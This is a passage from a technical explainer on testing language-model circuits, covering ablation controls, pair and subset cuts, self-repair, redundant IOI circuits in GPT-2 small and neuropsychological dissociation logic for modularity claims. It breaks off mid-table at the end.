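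A drop can have a low p-value and still be small. Suppose random cuts lower GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI by about 0.001, and the tested cut lowers it by 0.02. The tested cut causes a larger drop than any of the controls, but that drop is less than 1% of the model's intact score of 3.56. A useful report therefore gives the drop as a share of the intact score, along with the range of drops from the random cuts.

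### Testing published circuits against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are synthetic. They were made by using the compiler Tracr to turn two short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit for each. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of x's so far. The other four circuits come from trained models. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing a span of years are from GPT-2 small. An induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit, which names the next argument in a Python function's documentation, are from two small transformers without MLP blocks.

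The minimality test is the one that cuts single connections. For a connection e in a circuit C, with s as the task score, Shi and colleagues measure

δ(e, C) = E |s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)|.

δ is the average absolute change in score, over prompts x with answers y, when the researcher removes e from C. Everything outside C is already knocked out, so the cut takes place in the isolated subnetwork. δ ignores the direction of the change, so a large δ doesn't necessarily mean the cut lowered the score. For example, if a cut raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average drop is 0 but δ is 1.

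The test also requires an estimate of δ for a connection that the circuit could do without. Shi and colleagues add a random path from the model's input to its output, which produces an "inflated" circuit Cᴵ. They then cut one of the added connections, eᴵ, and measure the change. They drew 10,000 random connections for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for each of the others. The method assumes that the added path is unnecessary, although a random path could contain a useful route by chance.

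The hypothesis under test is that the circuit needs the connection e*:

H₀: P(δ(e*, C*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ)) > q*, with q* = 0.9.

Under H₀, cutting e* changes the score more than at least 90% of random cuts do. The test counts how many random cuts have a smaller effect than cutting e* and rejects H₀ if the count is too low. For example, if the count is 850 out of 1,000, the test classifies the connection as unnecessary, because a connection with a true rate of 90% would have a count that low less than once in a million times. If the count is 880, p is about 0.02, which is not low enough to reject H₀ after a Bonferroni correction for 50 connections. A circuit fails the test if even one of its connections is classified as unnecessary.

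Shi and colleagues' test favors the published circuit because it counts a connection as necessary until the connection clearly fails to beat 90% of the controls. The earlier example with 200 controls started from the opposite assumption, that a connection was ordinary until it beat nearly all of them.

Their other four tests concern the circuit as a whole:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit C* and the full model M should outscore each other about equally often. With Δ = s(C*(x), y) − s(M(x), y), the hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1, so the circuit should do better on 40% to 60% of prompts.
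- **Independence:** If the circuit alone carries the task, the network without it should produce scores that have no statistical relation to the intact model's scores. Shi and colleagues measure the relation with a statistic that also detects non-linear dependence, and shuffle the scores to see how large it becomes by chance.
- **Sufficiency:** The circuit should be closer to the model than most random circuits Cʳ. Let F be the average squared gap between two networks' scores. The circuit passes if the data show that P(F(M, C*) < F(M, Cʳ)) is at least 0.9.
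- **Partial necessity:** Removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one. If M∖C is the model without circuit C, the circuit passes if the data show that P(F(M, M∖C*) > F(M, M∖Cʳ)) exceeds 0.9.

Shi and colleagues build the random circuits from random input-to-output paths, adding paths until they reach the desired number of connections. For partial necessity, they drew the random circuits first from the connections outside C* and then from the whole model. The synthetic circuits met all three of the strict criteria, while the others had mixed results:

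| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to remove than connections outside it | Worse to remove than connections from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| Span of years | fail | fail | fail | yes | yes |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear | yes | no |

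The IOI circuit came closest to equivalence, outscoring the model on 24% of prompts. All four circuits from trained models did well on sufficiency. The IOI and span-of-years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

The docstring circuit shows how a control can be too easy to beat. Shi and colleagues count it as minimal in the main text, but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones. They could remove a few of its connections without affecting faithfulness, and they explain that the random cuts all had effects close to zero. Even a tiny effect can exceed such a reference. The span-of-years and IOI circuits failed on minimality, and about half of the connections in the first and about 20% of those in the second could be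 removed without a loss of faithfulness.

In the partial necessity test, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the IOI and span-of-years tasks than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Knocking out only the circuit may do more damage because parts outside it that oppose the answer keep running, and push the score further from its original value than a complete knockout does. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

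Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes when the data contain no clear evidence against it. That is more likely with little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. All five tests, like faithfulness and completeness, use only the circuit's own task, so passing them cannot establish modularity.

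### Extracting the subnetwork again

A subnetwork can beat every random control even if a second extraction would find a different subnetwork. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should predict the sixth word next. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and one mixture. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of each of these five versions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

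Every circuit performed better than all 100 random subgraphs with the same number of connections. This test was easy to pass because the random subgraphs were unlikely to contain a working path. The circuits in the largest model kept an average of 2.8% of its connections, and a random subgraph of that size would contain any particular chain of three connections with a probability of about 0.028³, or 0.00002. Removing the circuits left the models with at most one right answer in 225.

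By these standards, all 75 circuits were good, but they differed considerably from one another. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from different samples of the same range had an overlap of only 0.385. The low overlap between ranges is therefore not enough to show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Across the five models, changing the range lowered the overlap by 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but comparable to the variation between repeated extractions.

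The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. A circuit tested on another sample from its own range kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy. The researchers also added the connections found only in one range's circuits to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the range they came from and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% did. Between 87% and 93% of these supposedly specialised connections appeared in only one of the three extractions.

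The same procedure can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The test used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or give a memorised answer. In six of these models, removing the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and removing the MLP blocks there impaired only recall of memorised answers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

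A researcher should therefore extract the subnetwork several times and cut, one at a time, the connections that recur in most extractions. The researchers recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion or more parameters. A connection that appears only once may be one of several interchangeable ones, in which case a small drop reflects which one the search method happened to select. Repeated extractions also provide a baseline for comparing tasks. If circuits from two samples of IOI prompts overlap by 0.40, an overlap of 0.38 between an IOI circuit and an arithmetic circuit is no evidence that the two skills use separate subnetworks.

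## What happens when a circuit's connections are cut one at a time?

Cutting one connection in a language model usually changes its performance very little, even when cutting the whole circuit destroys its ability to do the task. The connection may do nothing, other routes may make up for its loss, or its effect may be too small to measure. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by cutting connections in pairs, in groups and, for very small circuits, in every possible combination.

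### Building a circuit from single cuts

ACDC, the program that automated circuit search in 2023, works by making single cuts. Let G be the full model and H the part of its graph that remains at a given point in the search, so that H = G at the start. Conmy and colleagues go through the graph from the output backwards and compute, for each connection e,

KL(G‖H without e) − KL(G‖H),

where KL(G‖H) is the average divergence between the predictions of G and H. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC removes e for good, and every later test takes place in the smaller graph. Otherwise e stays.

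Testing the circuit by cutting its surviving connections again is therefore partly circular. Each connection is in the circuit because cutting it raised the divergence by at least τ, so cutting it again with the same prompts and replacement values will probably do the same. The test adds information only where it differs from the search, for example by using new prompts, cutting in the full network or measuring the effect on another task.

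The order of the cuts can affect which connections remain. In the earlier network with two identical routes, ACDC removes whichever route it tries first, because the other still produces the answer. It then has to keep the remaining route.

The order of the cuts also matters in real models. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, yet ACDC has to try them in some order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports repeated runs on IOI that shuffled the heads within each layer but kept the same threshold. When signals from corrupted prompts replaced those on the cut connections, the circuits averaged 353 connections and 91% accuracy. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

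A connection that ACDC leaves out may still be important. If the threshold τ is 0.004 and 100 successive cuts each raise the divergence by 0.003, ACDC makes all 100 and the divergence rises by 0.3. Conmy and colleagues found that the search tends to miss parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. It recovered them only with very small thresholds.

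Methods that estimate the effect of each cut from gradients are less circular, because the estimates are imperfect. Senthil Kumar compared scores from a version of EAP-IG with the measured effects of single cuts in a coarse, 325-connection graph of GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was 0.545, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

### Shrinking circuits until every combination can be tested

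Circuits from unmodified models often have hundreds of connections, too many to test in every combination. Senthil Kumar therefore used a method called Circuit Condensation to train models to perform a task through fewer connections. In each round, the method ranks the remaining connections with EAP-IG and cuts the weakest 30%. It then trains an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, so that the reduced network reproduces the original model's predictions.

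A round counts only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 points of the full network's. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, must also not rise by more than 5% on a mix of other material. If either condition fails, the program restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

The experiment covered four tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, continuing a repeated word pair, and completing a Python function's documentation) and eight models with up to four billion weights. Three runs of each combination produced 96 circuits with between 3 and 1,976 connections. Circuits that EAP-IG found in the unmodified models were on average 8.1 times as large as these at comparable accuracy. Running the same program without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so the reduction in size came mainly from changing the model.

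Senthil Kumar then removed each circuit while leaving the rest of the model running, and compared this with removing an equal number of random connections. In a separate test, the program cut the circuit's connections one at a time, using a sample of 120 for the larger circuits, and counted how many cuts lowered accuracy by at least 5 points. The table gives medians:

| Task | Intact accuracy | Circuit removed | Random connections removed | Connections in circuit | Share that cost 5 points or more alone |
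|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 38 | 15% |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 234 | 4% |
| Repeated word pair | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 98 | 12% |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 497 | 2.5% |

Removing the circuit reduces the model to chance at choosing between the two names on IOI. On the other tasks it performs below chance, because the replacement signals come from prompts with a different answer. On agreement, for instance, they favor the opposite verb form. The random sets match the circuits only in number of connections, so they are a weak control, but the gap between the two is very large on three of the four tasks.

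The low shares in the last column partly reflect the size of the circuits, so they are not clear evidence of redundancy. When many connections share a loss, most single cuts will do little damage even if nothing compensates for them. Removing the IOI circuit lowers the score by 47 points. If the effects of single cuts added up, at most nine of its 38 connections (24%) could lower the score by 5 points each. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 4% for agreement, 20% for the word pairs and 4% for the Python task. These ceilings are rough because they combine separate medians, but the observed shares are not far below them.

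The shares rule out a single chain in which every connection is essential, since each cut would then cause the full 47-point drop. The smallest circuits, those with at most eight connections, come closest to this pattern, with a median share of 100%. In the largest circuit for the Python task, no single cut reached the threshold.

The median share was 0% in circuits that came from unmodified models and were chosen to match the condensed circuits in accuracy. Researchers normally extract circuits of this kind, so a test that looks for 5-point losses in accuracy will often find nothing. The matched circuits are also larger than the condensed ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the matched circuit has 256 connections and the condensed one has 58. The logit difference might still show an effect where accuracy does not.

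Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in each of the 19 circuits small enough to allow it, those with at most 13 connections. This took 5,952 trials. Eleven circuits were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset kept accuracy within the tolerance. Seven others had one to three connections that could be removed, and the last had 12 connections when 3 would have been enough. The reported sizes imply that 17 of the 19 circuits came from two Gemma models. None came from the agreement task, whose circuits were all too large for this test.

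Single cuts can't show that a circuit is minimal. If one connection raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, cutting either changes the score, but cutting both leaves it unchanged. A researcher who tested only single cuts would keep both.

### What pairs add

Pair cuts reveal how two connections work together. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be the drops from cutting connections i and j separately, and dᵢⱼ the drop from cutting both. Their interaction is

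dᵢⱼ − (dᵢ + dⱼ).

Three simple arrangements give different results, shown here in points of accuracy:

| Arrangement | dᵢ | dⱼ | dᵢⱼ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Two links in one chain | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Two routes, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |

Senthil Kumar tested all pairs in the circuits from 48 runs, using 169,476 cuts. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair, including those with only three connections. Of the strong pair effects, 87% were smaller than the sum of the single effects, as in the chain. The paper attributes this to the right answer's limited lead over competing answers. If one cut removes most of that lead, a second has less left to remove. Under either explanation, backup routes seem to be less common in these circuits.

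That finding may not hold for the original models, because the adapter changed the network and could have removed some of its redundancy. In GPT-2 small, the condensed IOI circuit lacks three of the eight backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified, while the matched circuit from the unmodified model lacks one.

The condensed circuits stay close to the original models in other respects. They gave the same answer as the original models in a median of 96.5% of cases, and typically all of their connections also appear in the circuit that EAP-IG finds in the original model, compared with 8% expected by chance. But two circuits can share connections without having the same backups. Pair tests on the matched circuits would have needed a median of 55 times as many cuts, and Senthil Kumar estimated that they would take less than a day in only 15 of the 32 combinations of task and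 model.

### Three connections in GPT-2 small

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes an extreme interaction in an unmodified model. The researchers took IOI sheaves from many separate searches and kept only the connections that they had in common. Eleven shared connections still gave more than 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero. The researchers then searched within these eleven and found three connections that reached 86.7% alone. They form a chain:

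embedding → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → final output.

Head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer, since the numbering starts at zero. It is a surprising choice because Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The isolated chain may solve the task by a shortcut. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend to all positions equally, so it would lower a name's score once for every mention. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once, so Mary would have the higher score. The full network need not work this way, because there the head can attend to some positions more than others.

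The researchers also cut the three connections in every combination. The last column here shows what accuracy would be if the single effects added up:

| Connections cut | Accuracy | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | |
| Embedding → MLP block | 99.9% | |
| MLP block → head | 99.9% | |
| Head → output | 99.8% | |
| MLP block → head, and head → output | 31.6% | 99.7% |
| Embedding → MLP block, and head → output | 31.4% | 99.7% |
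| Embedding → MLP block, and MLP block → head | 31.3% | 99.8% |
| All three | 31.2% | 99.6% |

Cutting any two connections lowers accuracy by about 68 points, more than 200 times the drop expected from the single cuts. Accuracy falls well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the model now chooses the repeated name in more than two-thirds of cases.

Using accuracy as the measure could explain part of the contrast, because accuracy changes only when the answer does. But the third cut's result contradicts the idea that each cut reduced the right name's lead by the same amount. If the lead varies across prompts in a bell curve, its average was 3.1 standard deviations above zero before the second cut, when accuracy was 99.9%, and 0.5 below zero after it, when accuracy was 31.4%. Another drop of 3.6 standard deviations would have brought accuracy close to 0%, but it stayed at 31.2% after the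 third cut.

The three connections are wired in series, but the results look more like a system in which any two of three elements are enough. A chain with a simple backup also doesn't fit the results, because cutting any one link would stop the signal through the chain and the backup would take over. Cutting a second link should then change nothing, so accuracy should stay near 99.9% in every row.

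Each of the three parts also has other routes to the output, which might help explain the pattern. Cutting the embedding's connection to the first MLP block changes everything the block sends to the rest of the network. But the other two connections involve only head 10.7. Once its connection to the output is cut, that head can affect the answer only through the last two MLP blocks and the heads of the last layer, so it's hard to see why also changing its value input would ruin performance.

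The 99.9% after the cut into the first MLP block is also surprising, because Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP block whose removal alone seriously harmed performance on IOI. After the cut, though, the block still receives signals from the first layer's heads. The results include no matched random pairs for comparison, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone draws general conclusions from it.

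The paper's text describes the single cuts as made within the three-connection sheaf, but according to the caption of the results table, all other connections in the model stayed active. The results therefore show that the cuts are harmless in the full model, but not what they would do in the isolated sheaf. There, the three connections are the only path from input to output, so any single cut would make the output the same for every prompt, and accuracy would fall to chance.

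Whether the core is necessary also depends on how broadly the task is defined. When the researchers barred the search from using the core's three connections, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. They then split the prompts by which of the two names comes first. For each half, the search found an accurate sheaf that excluded the core and used less than 3.5% of the connections.

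### Backup heads and self-repair

The usual explanation for harmless cuts is that other parts take over. In the IOI circuit, name mover heads normally copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The model could still do IOI after they removed any one block except the first, but not after they removed all the blocks after the first together.

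Whole layers can compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts and found that another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training and so encourages spare routes. The researchers also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the most likely next token. As explained earlier, such opposition can weaken after a cut, offsetting some of the damage.

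*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended these findings to ordinary text and several model families. When a single head was removed, later parts of the model compensated only partially, and by amounts that varied a lot between prompts. One cause was the normalisation step before the logits, which scales the running sum to a standard size. In a simplified example, the sum has 4 units supporting the right answer and 3 unrelated units. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the support after scaling is 4/5 = 0.80. If a cut halves the support to 2 units, the length falls to √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 and the scaled support to 0.55. The scaled support therefore drops by 31% rather than 50%, even though no other part has changed what it does.

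Because the amount of self-repair varies, a connection that causes a drop of 0.02 when cut doesn't necessarily contribute less to the intact network than one that causes a drop of 0.04.

### Do several circuits work at once?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that a single cut does little mainly because several circuits already support the same task during normal operation, rather than because backups take over after the cut. The researchers ran 20 searches for IOI sheaves, with a penalty for reusing connections that an earlier search had chosen. The sheaves averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in all 20. Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size from another family, showed the same pattern with lower accuracy.

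These results cast doubt on the idea of a single IOI circuit, but they don't show that all the sheaves are active in the intact model. Testing a sheaf means setting about 97% of the connections to zero, so a sheaf could include backup heads that start working only because the usual heads are off. A more direct test would measure how much each part contributes to the right answer before and after cutting a single connection. If other parts contribute more after the cut, they are acting as backups. If their contributions stay the same and the model still answers correctly, it was already using several routes.

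The sheaves are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. The two IOI sheaves with the 4.1% overlap have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, about twice the 46 expected by chance. Removing the smaller sheaf leaves 1,193 of the larger one's connections in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. If the larger sheaf were an independent second route, the model could still do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both sheaves, or the larger sheaf works only when the rest of the network is inactive. The three-connection core may well be among the shared connections, since removing it from the sheaves lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%.

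The two sheaves use many of the same heads and MLP blocks, with a 64.2% overlap in whole parts, but connect them differently. Removing whole parts would therefore damage both sheaves, while cutting single connections might damage neither.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that different circuits for the same task must exist. It treats a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of its connections' effects and divides the possible sums into a limited number of ranges. If there are more circuits than combinations of ranges, two circuits must produce nearly the same output.

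The guarantee is weak for a model as small as GPT-2 small. The proof uses only 12 × 13 = 156 removable connections, one for each head and MLP block, so there are at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With two scores per prompt and 11 ranges per score, 22 prompts are enough to produce more combinations than that (11⁴⁴ ≈ 7 × 10⁴⁵). The case for coexisting circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

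### The best single connections don't make a circuit

If single cuts can miss important connections, ranking connections by single cuts may not yield a working circuit. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows a map of real fly neurons, and its developers trained it to estimate how a scene moves. It has 604 connections, each representing all the contacts from one cell type to another, so a single cut removes many contacts between individual cells.

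Dhawan cut each of the 604 connections, one at a time, in ten trained versions of the model and ranked the connections by the effect of cutting them. Dhawan then kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with the full model on eight clips of moving patterns. A clip counted as reproduced if the estimated direction was within 45° of the full model's, the estimated strength was between half and double the full model's, and the network's activity stayed within bounds.

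Reproducing six of the eight clips took a median of 320 of the model's 604 connections, and in at least one version it took all of them. The connections were ranked by actually cutting them, so errors in estimated scores can't explain the result. A more direct search, which added whichever connection improved the clips most, also failed to reproduce six clips within 60 connections in any of the ten versions.

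Some small sets passed when Dhawan replaced the missing signals with their averages on the same clip instead of zeros. But only 3 of 16 such sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages differed from clip to clip, so they carried information about the motion and made the sets look sufficient.

Adding connections in groups worked more often than adding them one at a time on a narrower test, which measured whether eight types of motion-sensing cell kept their preferred direction. A search that added single connections reached the required score in none of the ten versions within 60 additions, because the score often didn't change after an addition. A search that added all of a cell type's outgoing connections at once succeeded in six. Dhawan then pruned the 71 to 164 added connections to between 13 and 31, in addition to a common core of 184.

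The success depends partly on how the test was defined. When Dhawan also required the cells' responses to have roughly their normal strength, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed. Although the model is very different from a transformer, the experiment shows that measuring the exact effect of cutting each connection on its own can fail to reveal a compact set of connections that work together.

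### Reading a cut that changes nothing

When a single cut in the full network has no measurable effect, the network doesn't need that connection on the tested prompts while everything else is in place. The connection may still carry information the model uses, because another route may carry the same information or a later part may compensate for the loss.

Each cut may also have a real effect that is too small for the test to detect. If none of 96 answers changes after a cut, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. In a circuit of 38 connections, losses of 1.2 points each would add up to the roughly 46 points that the model loses without its IOI circuit.

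Cutting a connection must clearly lower performance on the circuit's own task before a comparison with another task can show whether the circuit is modular. If performance on the circuit's own task doesn't change, the test leaves that question open.

One way to obtain such a drop is to cut the connection again after removing a suspected backup. The drop from this second cut is dᵢⱼ − dⱼ, where j is the backup. In the three-connection core, cutting the link from the MLP block to the head causes a drop of 0.1 points in the intact model, but 68.2 points after the link from the head to the output has been cut. The first link can therefore matter, but only in a network that is already damaged.

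Testing all pairs finds such cases without a prior suspicion, but the number of trials rises quickly. Senthil Kumar needed 137 seconds for 256 single cuts on IOI in GPT-2 small, or about 0.54 seconds per cut. At that speed, complete tests of larger and larger sets would take:

| Connections | All single cuts | All pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 seconds | 42 seconds | 73 minutes |
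| 58 | 31 seconds | 15 minutes | 5 billion years |
| 256 | 2 minutes | 5 hours | out of reach |
| 2,041 (whole coarse graph) | 18 minutes | 13 days | out of reach |
| 32,491 (whole fine graph) | 5 hours | 9 years | out of reach |

Cutting every pair of connections within an ordinary circuit is therefore practical in a small model. Finding a backup outside the circuit is harder because it requires searching the rest of the graph as well. Cutting pairs also misses any case with three interchangeable routes, since one route remains after two cuts.

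Cutting a group of connections together takes only one trial and can overcome any number of backups, provided they are all in the group, but it can't show which connections matter. Repeatedly halving the group doesn't reliably identify them, because two interchangeable routes may fall into different halves, and cutting either half alone will then seem harmless. It's better to group connections by function, for example by putting those from the name mover heads and their backups together.

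Cutting larger groups of connections also makes it harder to compare tasks, because each added cut disturbs signals that other skills may use. Even random cuts can have a large effect. In Senthil Kumar's agreement test, random removal alone lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.62. Each group cut should therefore be compared with cuts to random groups of the same size and type, measured on every task in the comparison.

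## What does it mean when one task falls further than another?

Suppose that cutting a connection from task A's subnetwork lowers accuracy on A by 12 points and on B by 5. The larger drop on A could mean that the two tasks use partly separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s, because they also infer how a system is organised from what it can no longer do after damage.

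### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task but spares another, or impairs it much less. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the modern debate to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who wrote in 1955 about damage to the temporal lobes. Patients with this damage have trouble telling things apart by sight. If they can still do so by touch, Teuber argued, it may only be because both abilities depend on the temporal lobes and the visual one is more vulnerable. Better evidence would include damage elsewhere that impairs discrimination by touch but not by sight. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

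A single dissociation is weak evidence of modularity because the harder task may simply be more fragile. In 1930, Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. Tim Shallice later gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for each. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on one resource, and the damage leaves only enough for the easier task.

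Artificial networks behave the same way. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on patterns that followed a rule and patterns that didn't, and presented some of each kind 20 times as often as others. The network learned the regular and frequent patterns first, and by the end of training their outputs were furthest from the threshold between right and wrong. As Bullinaria removed connections at random, the network also kept getting those patterns right the longest, although it processed all the patterns with the same hidden units.

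In a language model, the corresponding safety margin is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Suppose this lead varies across prompts in a bell curve, and a cut lowers its average by one standard deviation on each of two tasks. On an easier task with an average lead of 3 standard deviations, accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 97.7%. On a harder task with an average lead of 1, it would fall from 84% to 50%. The same reduction in the lead would therefore lower accuracy by about 2 points on the easier task and 34 on the harder one.

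Chater points out that even a single dissociation can be informative if whole classes of models can't reproduce it. For example, if random cuts nearly always harm task A before task B, fragility can't easily explain a cut that harms B and spares A.

### Putting two tasks on one scale

Tasks also differ in how far they can fall. A common correction divides the drop by the accuracy that the intact model has above chance:

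normalised drop = (intact accuracy − accuracy after the cut) / (intact accuracy − chance).

Suppose that the intact model scores 98% on task A and 60% on task B, and that guessing would give 50% on both:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after the cut | 98% → 86% | 60% → 55% |
| Drop in points | 12 | 5 |
| Normalised drop | 12/48 = 25% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Drop in average lead, in standard deviations | 0.97 | 0.13 |
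| Share of average lead lost | 47% | 50% |

The cut harms A more in raw points but B more by normalised drop. The last two rows again rely on the assumption that leads follow a bell curve. In those rows, the absolute loss is much larger on A, while the proportional loss is nearly the same on both tasks. A claim that the cut is specific to A would therefore depend on the choice of scale.

Normalising also magnifies errors when the intact model is barely better than chance. An error of 3 points in the measured drop changes A's normalised drop by about 6 percentage points but B's by 30.

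On a task near its accuracy ceiling, the model can lose much of its margin for the correct answer before accuracy changes, and accuracy already at its floor can't fall any further. No formula can recover effects that don't show up in the scores, so it helps to choose tasks on which the intact model has similar accuracy, well away from both limits, and to make an easy task harder if necessary. There is also no direct way to compare changes in scores with different units, such as a loss of 0.5 in logit difference on IOI and a rise of 3 in perplexity on ordinary text.

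### Two cuts and two tasks

A second cut makes it possible to compare each task with itself. Let a be a connection from A's subnetwork and b a connection from B's, and write d for the drop:

| | Drop on task A | Drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a | d_A(a) | d_B(a) |
| Cut b | d_A(b) | d_B(b) |

The interaction contrast measures whether the gap between the tasks depends on which connection the researcher cuts:

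I = [d_A(a) − d_B(a)] − [d_A(b) − d_B(b)].

Rearranging the terms gives

I = [d_A(a) − d_A(b)] + [d_B(b) − d_B(a)].

The first bracket of the rearranged version measures how much more cut a harms A than cut b does, and the second measures how much more cut b harms B than cut a does. Modularity predicts that both are positive. A positive total is not enough to confirm this, because one large positive bracket can outweigh a negative one.

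Shallice showed how a single resource can produce this misleading result. Suppose performance on A holds up under light damage but collapses under severe damage, while performance on B declines steadily. Light damage lowers A by 5 points and B by 30, and severe damage lowers A by 90 and B by 80. Light damage harms B more and severe damage harms A more, so the results resemble a double dissociation, although the severe damage spares neither task. If the severe damage is cut a and the light damage is cut b, the contrast is (90 − 80) − (5 − 30) = 35. Rearranged by task, it is (90 − 5) + (30 − 80) = 85 − 50 = 35. The second bracket is negative because the severe damage was worse for B as well as for A, as one would expect if the tasks share a resource.

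When both brackets are positive, the results cross over, so one task suffers more from the first cut and the other task suffers more from the second. If both tasks relied on one shared resource, a difference in their fragility couldn't explain this, because having less of the resource never improves performance. Bullinaria describes such a cross-over in two patients, each of whom read one kind of word better than the other patient did. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, and the other read 13% and 67%.

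The cross-over also solves the problem of units. Each bracket compares two results on the same task, so its sign stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Such rescaling can change the size of I, so a large contrast on an arbitrary scale means little.

Functional modularity requires more than a cross-over, in which each cut harms a different task more. If cut a lowers the score on task A by 40 points and on task B by 30, and cut b does the reverse, each cut harms one task by only 10 points more than the other. Both cuts still do serious harm to both tasks, so the skills are only slightly separable. A study should report all four drops as well as the contrast, and compare each with matched random cuts.

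### When skills share connections or one needs the other

Cutting a shared connection should harm both tasks, but the amount of overlap between two subnetworks doesn't reliably predict how much each task's performance drops. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) pruned whole attention heads in BERT, an older language model, and calculated dissociation scores for pairs of tasks from a set of five. For two of the tasks, the partner with the most overlap in pruned heads had the lowest dissociation score, but for sentiment classification, the partner with the most overlap had the second-highest score.

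If task B is a step in task A, cutting a connection that B needs should harm both tasks, while cutting one that only A needs should harm A alone. The connections that only A needs may form a clearly separate part of the network, but no cut will harm B and spare A.

A double dissociation can show that one skill is not nested in another. In the 1960s, psychologists generally believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM, who after surgery could repeat six digits but could not store new events, fitted this theory. Then Warrington and Shallice described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but stored new material normally. Davies explains that this case shifted support towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

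*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) studies a possible hierarchy of skills in GPT-2 small. The previous-token skill carries information from one token to the next. Induction continues "A B ... A" with "B", and needs the previous-token skill to record that B came after A. In-context learning, which follows a pattern set by worked examples in the prompt, should need both of these skills.

They split each layer into terms that add up to its output and prune the resulting graph of connections. They then look for paths, or chains of connections, that recur on prompts requiring a skill but disappear when they alter the prompts to remove the need for it. In the test, they removed whole sets of paths from the pruned graph and recorded how often it still produced the original next token. The last column gives the range over four sets of in-context learning prompts:

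| Paths removed | Previous-token prompts | Induction prompts | In-context learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
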